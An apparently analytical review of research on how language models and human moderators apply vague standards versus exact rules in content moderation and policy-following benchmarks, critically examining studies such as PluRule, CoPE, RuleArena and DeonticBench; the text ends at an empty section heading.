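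In both cases, the bot applied its rule exactly but missed the norm behind it. A bot that follows its filter without error can still have a very high error rate when its decisions are compared with those of the moderators who wrote the filter. In gaming communities, moderators disputed 61% of decisions about banned content, and Alipour and colleagues think poor keyword filters are the likely cause. The link limit that blocks a helpful reading list has the same defect.

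The paper reports that 46% of actions in disputed cases belong to cases involving at least one bot, counting people's actions in those cases. It also reports that a bot acted first and a person acted last in 87% of disputed sequences. Long arguments between people would add many actions but few sequences, so the two figures could in principle differ.

A difference this large seems implausible, though. The cases with a bot contain 266,786 actions, so there are at most about 133,000 of them. Only 7.8% of sequences began and ended with a person, so at most about 11,000 disputes were between people alone. Yet the paper attributes 311,465 actions to those disputes, or at least 27 per comment. The two figures probably describe different sets of cases, and neither is a reliable estimate of how many disputes bots cause.

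A reversal also doesn't always mean that a moderator disagreed with the bot. In 93% of the sequences in which a bot acted first and a person second, the bot removed the comment and the person then approved it. The researchers call this overmoderation. But some communities use filters to hold comments until someone can review them. According to one bot message in the data, its subreddit now filters all comments by default. A moderator who approves a harmless comment there is completing a routine check, not disagreeing with the filter.

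This helps explain the models' results on bot decisions. The models did almost as well on disputes that involved a bot as on undisputed human decisions, and PVI was higher for these disputes too. When a sentence contains "entrenched", a model can easily detect that the comment is unrelated to the ban. But on undisputed bot decisions, the models did about as badly as on disputes between people.

Alipour and colleagues conclude that the undisputed bot decisions are also intrinsically hard to predict from text. Another explanation is that many labels are wrong. Most undisputed cases contain a single action, so the recorded decision is often the bot's alone. If a filter removes a harmless comment and nobody notices, the removal is recorded as correct, and a model that would approve the comment is scored as mistaken. Some filters also act on information the models were not given, such as the age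 of an account. The researchers tried to exclude such removals but acknowledge that some may remain. An exact rule can therefore look difficult on a benchmark even though a bot applies it without error.

Android Authority (2026) reports that Reddit is testing Rules Hub, an alternative to keyword filters that uses language models to judge whether a post matches the "intent" of a community's rule. Moderators decide whether the system removes suspected violations or only flags them, and over 700 communities have joined the tests. Facebook moved from standards to rules because its reviewers could not agree on what the standards meant. Reddit is moving partway back toward standards, on the assumption that a language model can apply a rule's purpose better than a word list can.

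### Vague norms that everyone shares

In a much larger sample of communities, different norms are hard to classify. *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) collected 13,371 violations from 1,989 subreddits, using public messages in which moderators told users what rule they had broken. It paired each violation with another comment from the same discussion, one that no moderator had replied to. For each comment, a model has to pick the broken rule from the community's list or answer that no rule was broken. A model that always answers that no rule was broken is right half the time.

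OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right on only about 58% of comments, even with a high reasoning setting. Its accuracy was 69% for civility rules and 63% for self-promotion rules, but 47% for rules requiring evidence, 44% for relevance rules and 43% for rules on low-effort comments. In the last three categories, flagging nothing would have been more accurate.

Civility is a very vague norm, yet GPT-5.2 did better on it than on rules about evidence, where a model could check whether a comment cites a source. "Low-effort" and "relevant" are vague too, but their meaning depends on the community, while most communities have a similar idea of an insult. How well GPT-5.2 does on a norm therefore seems to be related more to how widely people share it than to how precisely they can state it. Something like this would follow from Nay's argument about the word "fiduciary", since a model can learn a widely shared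 standard from general text.

One of the benchmark's examples shows a limit of its scoring. A subreddit for Santa Monica has a general rule about respecting other users and a narrower one against calling people paid shills just because they disagree. A user told another that he must work for Dell and insulted Dell. GPT-5.2 chose the respect rule, but the benchmark counts only the shill rule as correct. The comment arguably breaks both, so the model may have recognized the violation and still been marked wrong.

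Kachwala and colleagues also had three people check 100 of the moderators' messages, and all three agreed on 85. They were judging which rule each message referred to, so the check validates the labels but doesn't measure how often people agree on whether a comment broke a rule. The benchmark also pairs violations from before March 2023 with rules from November 2025. A forum that raised its limit from five links to eight between those dates would appear to have enforced its rule wrongly.

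Written rules can also differ from the rules that moderators enforce. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) tested classifiers on moderation decisions from 97 subreddits. ChatGPT did no better with a subreddit's rules than with only the subreddit's name, and the official wording of more specific rules often did not reveal the criteria behind them. Past decisions may supply some of what the wording leaves out. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested Jev, a model that reads text but returns only a choice or a score. Jev generally identified the broken rule more accurately when it also saw similar cases that moderators had already decided. Laya, a second model of the same kind, improved less consistently.

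Removal rates on Twitter seem at first to be higher for clear-cut categories. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), native speakers annotated 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. Five months later, scam tweets were 29 percentage points more likely than neutral ones to have disappeared, and adult content was 17 points more likely, but hateful tweets were barely more likely.

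Twitter removed violent hate no more often than other hate, even though the annotators agreed most about the extreme cases. Clarity therefore does not explain which posts it removed. Tonneau and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the company spent its moderation budget. A platform's removal rates reflect its priorities as well as its ability to recognize violations.

The classifiers in the same study give more direct evidence on a vague category. None could find most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many harmless ones. The most common false alarms were tweets that were profane or aggressive but didn't target a protected group, and the human annotators agreed only moderately on where hate begins. But the best classifier for each language ranked tweets well, placing about half of the hateful ones in the top 3.2% by score. A classifier can thus learn fairly well what "hateful"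 means without being able to draw the line where annotators do.

### The same posts under different questions

Comparisons between categories usually use different posts for each norm. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, avoided this by asking five questions about the same 300 TikTok posts. The posts related to the 2024 election in the German state of Saxony, and TikTok had removed all of them. They measured human agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa.

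For the two questions with an alpha above 0.667, they used an F1 score to compare each model's answers with the majority verdict. For the other three, they used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the share of a model's five runs that answered yes and the share of people who did. A lower Brier score means the model's answers were closer to people's.

| Is the post ... | Human agreement (alpha) | Measure | Gemma 12B | Gemma 27B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 72B |
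|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| political? | 0.81 | F1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| about Saxony or its election? | 0.74 | F1 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| meant to entertain? | 0.55 | Brier | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| intolerant? | 0.48 | Brier | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| meant to provoke reflection? | 0.38 | Brier | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

People agreed more about a post's subject than about its purpose or whether it was intolerant. Since the posts were the same for every question, this is better evidence than the Reddit categories that the question itself affects agreement. But both people and models did worse on the most factual question, whether a post concerns Saxony, than on the broader question of whether it is political. The Saxony question is close to a checkable fact, but answering it takes some knowledge of regional politics.

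The paper concludes that larger models do best where people agree but often trail medium-sized ones where people disagree. The results only partly support this. On the high-agreement questions, the two larger Gemma models were about equal. On the three low-agreement questions, the medium-sized Gemma was clearly better than the larger one on two, but the medium-sized Qwen was better than its larger counterpart only on intolerance.

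Overconfidence could explain why larger models sometimes do worse. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions makes them overconfident. Suppose three out of five people call a post intolerant. A model that labels it intolerant in every run matches the majority but gets a Brier score of 0.16, while one that does so in three runs out of five gets a perfect zero. A model that gave every post a 50% chance could never score worse than 0.25, yet the largest Gemma scored 0.31 on intolerance and 0.37 on entertainment.

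The study can't show that the model–human gap is larger on evaluative questions, because it uses F1 for some questions and Brier scores for others. A model might match the majority as often on "intolerant" as on "political" and still get a poor Brier score.

*Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared how much people disagreed with one another and with a model, but only on evaluative questions. In the study, 1,079 people rated 5,211 social media posts for the values they expressed, such as equality or tradition. Everyone who rated a post saying that not all disabilities are visible agreed that it strongly expressed concern for others and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. Across the dataset, people agreed little with one another and even less with an off-the-shelf GPT model.

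The researchers then trained a model on the ratings and adapted it to each person using a few of that person's answers. The model's predictions matched each person's ratings better than other people's ratings did. Careless mistakes alone could not produce this result, because nobody can predict them from a person's earlier answers. So at least part of the disagreement came from stable differences in how people understand the values, and a model can learn those differences if its training data preserve them.

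### Categories as a stand-in for rules and standards

Category comparisons suggest that moderators tend to disagree more when they must judge intent than when they can check form. They are much weaker evidence that bright-line wording causes the difference, partly because a single category can contain both bright-line rules and vague standards. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026) sorts Reddit rules into twelve categories by subject, and its rules on community safety range from a ban on posting users' personal information to "don't be a dick". A high dispute rate for harassment could therefore come mainly from the loosely worded rules or from the subject itself. Sorting the rules also takes some judgment, and three human coders reached an average kappa of only 0.65.

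*PluRule* also leaves out many decisions because it relies on removals that moderators publicly explained. Samory, Pamfile and colleagues point out in *Asking For It* that such datasets may favour certain kinds of violation and styles of moderation. A moderator who deletes forty identical advertisements may not write to the spammer, so the easiest applications of a norm may never enter the benchmark.

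The 24 communities in the disputes study are not typical of Reddit either. They chose to publish their logs, and most discuss politics or other controversial subjects. The researchers also kept only communities with at least 250 disputed cases that ended in approval and 250 that ended in removal, which excludes places where moderators seldom disagree. The overall dispute rate is therefore a poor guide to Reddit as a whole. Comparisons between categories within these communities are more reliable, but local practice affects them too. Alipour and colleagues estimated that Llama 70B had a 46% chance of matching an individual human moderator on a disputed case in a community one standard deviation below the average, and a 60% chance in one a standard deviation above it.

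To isolate the effect of wording, researchers have to change the policy while keeping the subject and the posts the same. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) comes closer to this by giving models more or less detailed versions of a policy.

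## Does turning a vague policy into detailed rules bring models and people closer?

When researchers apply a short policy and a detailed one to the same posts, the subject can't explain any difference in agreement.

But as Kaplow stressed, detail alone doesn't turn a standard into a rule. Most of the long policies that researchers have tested mix the two, like a policy that defines "spammy" as containing more than five links (a rule) or misleading claims about a product (a standard).

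A new policy can also affect agreement between models, between people, and between models and people, and it may not affect all three in the same way. Suppose a forum replaces "spammy" with a limit of five links, but its moderators keep approving helpful reading lists out of habit. Two models that count links will always agree with each other, but both will disagree with the moderators on every long reading list. Under the old wording, the models might have approved those lists too, in which case the new rule would have brought them closer to each other but further from the moderators. To detect this, an experiment would have to give both versions of the policy to both people and models. Each of the main studies covers only part of that experiment.

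Whether more agreement is an improvement depends on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2022) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive labelling. Descriptive guidelines invite raters to give their own views, so researchers can learn about the raters from their disagreements. When the guidelines are prescriptive, every rater has to apply one specified belief, and disagreement means that a rater made a mistake or that the guidelines left something open. A more detailed policy makes sense only for labels meant to be prescriptive.

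### From a paragraph to 300 lines

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) compares one-paragraph definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime with much longer documents, called "constitutions". Both authors work at Cisco AI Defense, which provides moderation systems to customers and so has an interest in the result.

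The harassment constitution is over 300 lines long. Under it, harassment requires a real target, hostile personal intent, and behaviour that is sustained, coordinated or threatening. It also contains a flowchart for checking these elements, rulings on borderline cases, and worked examples. Identifying "hostile personal intent" still takes judgment, but the document narrows the scope for it by excluding criticism and debate.

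Six models applied both versions to conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. They judged separately whether the user intended harm and whether harmful material appeared. The table shows how often five of them disagreed with the sixth, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, about the user's intent. Each cell gives disagreements per 1,000 conversations, first under the paragraph and then under the constitution.

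| Model | Harassment | Non-violent crime | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 → 0.7 | 6.2 → 1.4 | 1.5 → 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 → 1.0 | 10.1 → 1.6 | 2.7 → 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 → 0.4 | 7.2 → 2.8 | 2.9 → 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 → 5.9 | 19.2 → 5.1 | 5.6 → 2.2 |
| Safeguard 20B | 15.3 → 2.8 | 11.5 → 1.8 | 1.9 → 0.9 |

Across both kinds of verdict, disagreement ranged from about 2 to 66 per 1,000 under the paragraphs. Under the constitutions, it fell below 3 for the first three models in the table. GPT-5.4 Mini improved most, with its disagreement on harassment falling by a factor of 57. Hate speech left much less room for improvement, because even a short definition specifies attacks on protected characteristics such as race or religion. Gemini's disagreement with Opus on whether hateful material appeared fell only from 2.5 to 1.7, a change well within the margin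 of error.

The factor of 57 is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the improvement came from easy cases. For each category, Berlin and Swanda sampled 200 suspected violations and 1,000 conversations that were probably harmless. They weighted the results to match real traffic, in which suspected harassment makes up 0.88% of conversations. Even if two models disagreed on all 200 suspected violations, this would add only 8.8 disagreements per 1,000 conversations. So at least 14 of GPT-5.4 Mini's 22.9 disagreements per 1,000 under the paragraph must have come from the probably harmless conversations.

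The 0.4 that remained under the constitution must have come entirely from suspected cases, since one disagreement on a probably harmless conversation would have added about 1. That is 0.4 out of 8.8, so the two models still disagreed on roughly one suspected case in twenty. The constitution mainly stopped at least one of the models from flagging ordinary conversations. Berlin and Swanda attribute this to its explicit exclusions, such as fiction with no real target and hostility directed at an AI.

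Agreement between models is also weak evidence of accuracy when violations are rare, because two models that never flag anything agree perfectly. The harassment constitution pushes models toward fewer flags by telling them to flag a conversation only when every required element is "unambiguously present".

That instruction is itself a vague standard, and it caused some of the remaining disagreements. The three strongest models still disagreed 191 times across the two kinds of verdict. The researchers checked a sample and found that most of these cases were ambiguous. Each model cited a different provision of the same document, and a person could choose between them only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. In over twenty disagreements, a rule about slurs conflicted with an exemption for educational uses. A longer policy settles some borderline cases, but it also has more provisions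 that can conflict.

Some models make poor use of the extra text. GPT-5.4 Nano improved with the constitutions, but in most categories it still disagreed with Opus several times as often as the stronger models did. In 93% of their disagreements, Nano flagged the conversation and Opus didn't, typically because Nano reacted to a harmful keyword and didn't apply the exclusions. Training may matter as much as size, since Safeguard 20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI designed to read moderation policies, did nearly as well as the leading models on most measures.

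### Agreement without bright lines

Models can also agree more without any numbers or lists. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) examines the kind of principles that developers use to train chatbots. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of written principles, and its developers train it on the results. Many of these principles are very vague. OpenAI's 2024 alternative, rule-based rewards, uses fine-grained rules to determine how much reward a model earns in training for acceptable and unacceptable responses.

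He et al. adapted 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023, and had five open models judge whether chatbot responses complied with each one. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations. For a principle about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened on more than 85%.

The researchers then looked for better wordings. They had a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, apply each principle under twelve instructions adapted from legal interpretation, such as to read it narrowly or broadly. If a response complies under a share p of the twelve readings, the disagreement is the entropy,

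H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 0 when all twelve readings give the same verdict, about 0.41 when one differs, and 1 when they split six to six. A second model proposed rewrites of the five principles with the highest entropy, and the researchers selected ones that reduced it. The table gives the average entropy on 5,000 conversations set aside for testing.

| Original: a response must ... | Rewrite: a response must ... | Entropy |
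|---|---|---|
| "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | "not promote or condone" them | 0.265 → 0.027 |
| "respect" everyone's privacy, reputation and property | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345 → 0.096 |
| "respect" freedom of thought, expression and religion | contain nothing that "violates" it | 0.317 → 0.051 |
| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm" | 0.413 → 0.033 |
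| "minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks" | 0.337 → 0.016 |

None of the rewrites is a bright-line rule, and most are only slightly longer than the originals. The first three turn a duty to do something into a duty to avoid something. For example, a soup recipe does nothing to oppose slavery, so whether it complies with the original depends on how broadly one reads "oppose". It clearly doesn't promote slavery, so it complies with the rewrite. Most conversations have nothing to do with slavery, and settling whether they comply removes most of the disagreement.

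The rewrite also changes the meaning. A neutral account of the slave trade complies with the new version but arguably not with the old one. (The paper's discussion of this example mistakenly swaps the two versions.) Seven people compared the originals with the rewrites, and most saw no substantial shift in meaning for the versions in the table.

Low entropy alone is easy to achieve, since a principle that required every response to contain words would score zero. One of the two rewriting methods therefore penalises large edits, and He and colleagues acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule matches its author's intent. They didn't collect human verdicts on the conversations themselves, so their experiment can't show whether the rewrites narrowed the gap between models and people.

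In a separate test, He and colleagues kept the text unchanged and told all five models which method of interpretation to use. For each of the five principles tested, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the models received no instruction about method. Part of the disagreement over a vague standard thus comes from readers using different methods, and a policy's author can reduce it by specifying a method, without defining the standard further.

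### When people read the long version too

Berlin and Swanda also gave their constitutions to four human annotators, who labelled 392 conversations from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The table shows how often three of the annotators, and separately three leading models, failed to agree unanimously on the user's intent.

| Not unanimous, per 1,000 | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
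| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The paper concludes that models follow a detailed policy more faithfully than people do. But the large difference on non-violent crime may come mostly from one decision, whether to flag piracy. About 100 of the 392 conversations resembled a request to download a copyrighted film for free. The constitution lists piracy as a crime, yet three of the four annotators did not flag these requests. If the one who did was always among the three annotators in the table, piracy accounts for about 255 of the 301.

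A listed item is about as close to a bright-line rule as these documents come, so the annotators probably didn't misunderstand it. Berlin and Swanda think the annotators relied on a feeling that piracy isn't really a crime. A model that applied the text exactly would disagree with most of them on a quarter of the conversations. A model given only a general ban on non-violent crime might have treated piracy as the annotators did and agreed with them more often. In a case like this, a more exact policy can widen the gap between models and people.

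How far this happened is unclear. The paper reports only 91 cases, apparently across all three categories, in which most of the models disagreed with most of the people about intent. There were 100 piracy cases alone, so either most of the models agreed with the annotators on some of those, or the two counts use different labels.

When GPT-5.4 classified the same conversations for non-violent crime under six different definitions, its labels came closest to the human ones under the constitution. This is direct evidence that detail can narrow the gap between model and human labels, but the comparison favours the constitution because the annotators had read it and not the shorter definitions.

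Berlin and Swanda argue that such long documents exceed what a person can hold in working memory, so annotators fall back on intuition. This is plausible, especially since annotators had to judge several categories at once and sometimes picked only one when two applied. But no annotators worked from the short definitions, so the study can't show whether the long ones made people more or less consistent.

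The harassment constitution had the opposite problem from the piracy ruling, because people were nearly unanimous and the policy was too narrow. Its first version excluded political criticism of public figures. Against the human labels on HarmBench, that version had an F1 score of only 0.47 and missed 65% of what the annotators considered harassment. Of the 26 missed cases, 17 were requests to fabricate defamatory material about named politicians, and another six had a generic target, as in "bully a child". All four annotators had flagged 23 of the 26.

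Later versions raised the F1 score to 0.65, but they still missed 48% of the cases. Each revision began with conversations that models disagreed about, and a person then approved or rejected the proposed change. This method can easily overlook a case that every model gets wrong in the same way.

### Training on contradictory policies

Dave Willner, who wrote most of Facebook's 2009 rulebook, later helped build a model that applies such rulebooks. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, a classifier that takes a written policy as input. With nine billion parameters, it is small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Chakrabarti and Willner work at Zentropi, which released the model.

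The team first had to find ambiguous wording in its policies. For each of seven subjects, such as hate speech or drug sales, it drafted a moderately strict policy and had a language model paraphrase it. SafetyKit, a moderation tool built on GPT-4, then labelled the same posts under both versions. If a post received different labels, the wording was probably unclear, so staff reviewed the post, corrected the label and revised the policy. They repeated this until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 score above 0.9. For example, if SafetyKit flagged 100 posts under each version, more than 90 had to be the same posts.

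The team then wrote four variants of each policy, ranging from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects, it also made small changes to each variant, such as removing one group from a list of protected groups. This produced about 15 to 25 policies per subject, and the same post could violate one policy and be acceptable under another. A model that relied on its general sense of what is hateful would give the same answer under every policy and often be wrong, so it had to read the policy to do well in training.

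The researchers tested the model on posts and policy variants that were not in its training data, and compared it with GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024.

| F1 score | CoPE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Toxicity | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Self-harm | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Harassment | 0.73 | 0.30 |

Chakrabarti and colleagues say it is unclear whether the low score on harassment reflects inconsistent data or a harder subject. The score could also be low because a single post may not show who the target is or what happened before.

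The results show that a small model can learn to apply clear policies, including new ones on familiar subjects. They don't show that it would do worse with vague ones, because the team deliberately excluded those. It avoided criteria that would require readers to infer an author's intentions or judge whether a claim is true. It reasoned that a model could succeed on a vague policy by guessing what most people find offensive. That is a good reason to exclude vague policies from training, but it also implies that a model might match people quite well on a vague standard without reading the policy closely.

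The evidence that people found the policies clear is also weaker than the paper implies. The paper requires an F1 score of at least 0.9 between human readers, but the procedure it describes compares SafetyKit's labels under two paraphrases of a policy. This tests whether rewording the policy changes a machine's labels, not whether people agree with each other. Suppose neither version of a link policy specifies whether the same link pasted six times counts as one link or six. If SafetyKit counts six both times, the labels match and nobody reviews the post, even though moderators might be evenly split on it.

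The same process labeled most of the final test, with corrections by the team's own experts. CoPE's scores therefore measure how closely it matches SafetyKit and those experts. For hate speech, the team also tested CoPE and GPT-4o on Ethos, a benchmark by other researchers, and both scored 0.84.

### Rules, reasons and examples

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* comes closest to measuring how more detailed instructions affect the gap between models and people, because the human labels stay the same while the models' instructions change. Two researchers independently labelled each of 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, agreeing with a kappa of 0.81, and a third resolved most of their disagreements.

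Every model received a 242-word list of labels, such as "threat" and "rude", with a short description of each. Some prompts added about 1,200 words of detailed rules on what each label covers and excludes. Others added about 1,600 words from Bluesky's community guidelines, which explain the principles behind its policy, and some added both.

On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised every model's F1 score, by up to 25%. The rules also increased agreement between most pairs of models, while the guidelines alone made little difference. With the full policy, the F1 score was 0.60 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.52 for the open model Gemma 4, and 0.41 for GPT-5.6 Terra. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, F1 was high even with the short descriptions, and extra detail changed little.

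The improvement may have come from exceptions that the human labellers were already making. After a trial on 100 posts, they had written themselves a guide for hard cases, and they treated strong language as safe if it wasn't aimed at anyone. The short description of "rude" covers crude language "without constructive purpose", which would include much harmless swearing. The detailed version exempts crude language about a situation or an object, an exception that a model couldn't know about from the short description alone. If so, detail narrows the gap between models and people when it records what people already do. In the piracy case, the written rule contradicted what people did.

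The labellers worked from their own guide, not from the detailed rules given to the models. A language model drafted those rules, largely from the documentation of Hive, an image classifier that Bluesky uses. But the same research team prepared both the labelling guide and the prompts, so the guide and prompts may resemble each other more than a platform's policy would resemble its moderators' habits. The results on random posts also depend on very few violations, since only 2.7% of those posts were unsafe.

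The researchers also tried replacing the detailed rules with examples of Bluesky's past decisions. When they showed ten typical posts for each label, Gemini's F1 score was 0.59, equivalent to about one more false alarm than with the full policy. Gemma 4's score fell from 0.52 to 0.47. The best models applied Bluesky's standards about as well from examples as from written rules. However, the examples made Gemma 4 more than six times slower, partly because it had to process many extra images.

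The false alarm rate depended heavily on which examples the models saw. Across ten models, showing the past posts most similar to the one under review led to false alarms on 28.7% of random posts, compared with 13.6% when the examples were typical of their label. The researchers suspect that models matched superficial features. The label "Rude" accounted for 43% of all false alarms in the experiments with examples.

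A detailed policy also helps little if the model can't follow it. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained to detect a fixed list of harms, scored 0.14 on the random posts with its own policy and 0.24 with Bluesky's. The general-purpose model Llama 4 Scout scored 0.44. Training on many policies, as in CoPE, is meant to solve this problem but doesn't always succeed. Shieldstral, a small model trained to accept different policies, flagged 34% of the random posts and scored 0.13.

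Even with the full policy, Gemma 4 and another open model, Qwen 3.5, disagreed on some of the posts that Bluesky had moderated. Two of the researchers independently judged which model had made the better decision. When one model had called a post rude and the other had called it safe, the two researchers agreed with each other only 40% of the time. The detailed rules exempted harsh language that made a substantive criticism, but deciding whether a particular insult did so still took judgment, and the researchers often disagreed about it, as the models had.

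## Do language models apply exact rules more accurately in policy-following tests?

A model applying a policy can make two kinds of errors. It makes an interpretation error when it misunderstands what a norm means for the case at hand. It makes an execution error when it understands the norm but miscounts, gets the arithmetic wrong, loses track of a condition or forgets an exception. Exact wording prevents many interpretation errors, but exact policies also tend to contain more numbers and conditions, so they create more chances for execution errors.

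Suppose an airline charges $40 for each checked bag and another $100 for any bag over 50 pounds. Members of its loyalty programme check one bag free, business-class passengers pay the surcharge only above 70 pounds, and domestic flights carry half the surcharge. A member flies economy on a domestic route with bags weighing 42, 50 and 53 pounds. Two of the bags cost $40 each, and the 53-pound bag adds a $50 surcharge, so the total is $130. A model that doesn't apply the membership benefit will answer $170. A model that counts 50 pounds as over the limit will answer $180, and so will one that doesn't apply the domestic discount.

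Those are all execution errors, because the policy is clear on those points. But it is ambiguous about whether using the free allowance on the 53-pound bag also covers that bag's surcharge. If it does, the total would be only $80. The airline can settle this by adding a sentence, but the model will then have one more condition to apply.

Small execution errors add up. If a model gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get the total right only about 60% of the time. A model asked whether a fee is "fair" gives a single yes or no, and it can get half of such questions right by guessing.

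### Instructions that a program can check

The simplest tests use instructions that a short program can check. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) describes two of them. IFEval (2023) has 541 prompts with 25 types of instruction, such as word counts and required keywords. IFBench (2025) has 294 prompts with 58 new types, including copying text and manipulating individual characters.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced IFBench, found that most models overfit to a small set of instruction types and have difficulty with new ones. A high IFEval score may therefore reflect only a lot of practice with instructions such as word limits.

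Like the link limit, these instructions need some interpretation, such as whether "long-term" counts as one word or two. They are also an odd sample of exact rules. The IFBench paper acknowledges that its constraints can seem contrived and that many of the constraints people actually use are hard to check.

FollowBench includes some vague instructions, such as constraints on style, but it needs a language model to grade the responses. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, as the grader. If a model scores lower on FollowBench than on IFBench, the reason could be the instructions or the grader.

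### Policies with many conditions

*RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) tested models on real policies that combine many exact rules: American Airlines' baggage fees, US income tax and the National Basketball Association's rules on player transactions. The prompt contained all the relevant rules, which could run to 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For baggage and tax, programs computed the answers used to grade the models.

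On the easiest baggage problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet applied about 70% of the required rules and got 93% of those right, but it reached the correct total on only 4% of the problems. OpenAI's o1-preview applied 89% of the required rules, got 97% of those right, and reached the correct total on 54% of the problems. Problems with the most bags take more steps, though the policy is no vaguer. On these, o1-preview's accuracy on totals fell to 21%, even though it handled individual rules almost as well as before.

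Those models are now two years old, and newer work separates the two kinds of error more directly. *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to translate each policy into a logic program. Another model then only had to extract the facts of a case, such as the number and weight of the bags, and conventional software worked out the answer. The table compares this method's accuracy with that of models that read the policy and answered by themselves. The first three subjects come from RuleArena. In the fourth, a model decides whether workplace situations are safe or unsafe under a human-resources policy.

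| Model | Method | Baggage | Tax | Basketball | Workplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | Model alone | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| | With logic program | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Model alone | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| | With logic program | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Model alone | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| | With logic program | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.97 |
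| Granite 4.1 8B | Model alone | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| | With logic program | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.93 |

GPT-OSS went from 38% to 100% on baggage, so it must have understood the facts of every case. Its earlier errors came from choosing and combining the rules. The tax scores stop at 31% for all four models, probably because the logic program was incomplete. Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in some of their translations.

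The baggage policy was also ambiguous. In 94 of the 300 cases, the software found two or three permissible answers because the policy didn't specify which of several bags was the complimentary one. The researchers added an instruction to choose the cheapest answer. A model that chose differently would have made an interpretation error, even though every number in the policy is exact.

Models scored far higher on the workplace policy, which Nair and colleagues describe as subjective, than on the exact rules. The tasks differ too much for this result to count against the expectation that bright-line rules are easier to apply. A workplace question has two possible answers, while a baggage fee can be any of many amounts. The average prompt was 468 tokens for the workplace policy and 11,620 for baggage. The workplace policy also isn't especially vague, since one of its rules forbids working under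 the influence of drugs or alcohol.

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models on tax, baggage, state housing law and immigration appeals, concentrating on subsets of hard problems. Models either answered directly or wrote a program in the logic language Prolog for a computer to run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 6% of the hard baggage problems directly. When the models wrote programs with worked examples to follow, Claude solved 86% and OpenAI's o3 solved 91%. Without the examples, their programs solved only 6% and 19%. The examples may have helped the models interpret the policy as well as execute it, by showing which interpretation the benchmark uses.

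The researchers also sorted the errors in the programs that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 wrote for problems they failed in every run. The table shows the results when the models received worked examples.

| Subject | Wrong rule | Wrong facts | Numerical error | Programming bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed | 31% | 42% | 22% | 6% |
| Tax claims, true or false | 55% | 45% | – | – |
| Baggage fees | – | – | 100% | – |
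| Housing law | 97% | – | – | 3% |
| Immigration appeals | 43% | 12% | – | 42% |

The "wrong rule" column contains most of the interpretation errors, because it includes choosing the wrong statute and misreading who is eligible. These errors dominate in housing law, while the baggage errors are all numerical. But Dou and colleagues count failures of "bag count optimization" as numerical, and these may include mistakes about which bag goes free, which Nair and colleagues treated as an ambiguity in the policy. The baggage row may also describe very few problems. If it covers only those that all three models failed, it describes at most seven, because o3 solved 91% of the 80.

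Immigration appeals depend on several legal criteria at once, which makes them the closest thing in the benchmark to a vague standard. GPT-5.1 had the best score on them, a macro-F1 of 0.72 when it answered directly, but it solved only 28% of the baggage problems that way. These scores are not directly comparable, because guessing scores about 0.5 on a balanced set of appeals and almost zero on baggage. The appeals score is also imprecise, with a margin of error from 0.55 to 0.88, because there were only 28 hard appeals.

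### The newest models

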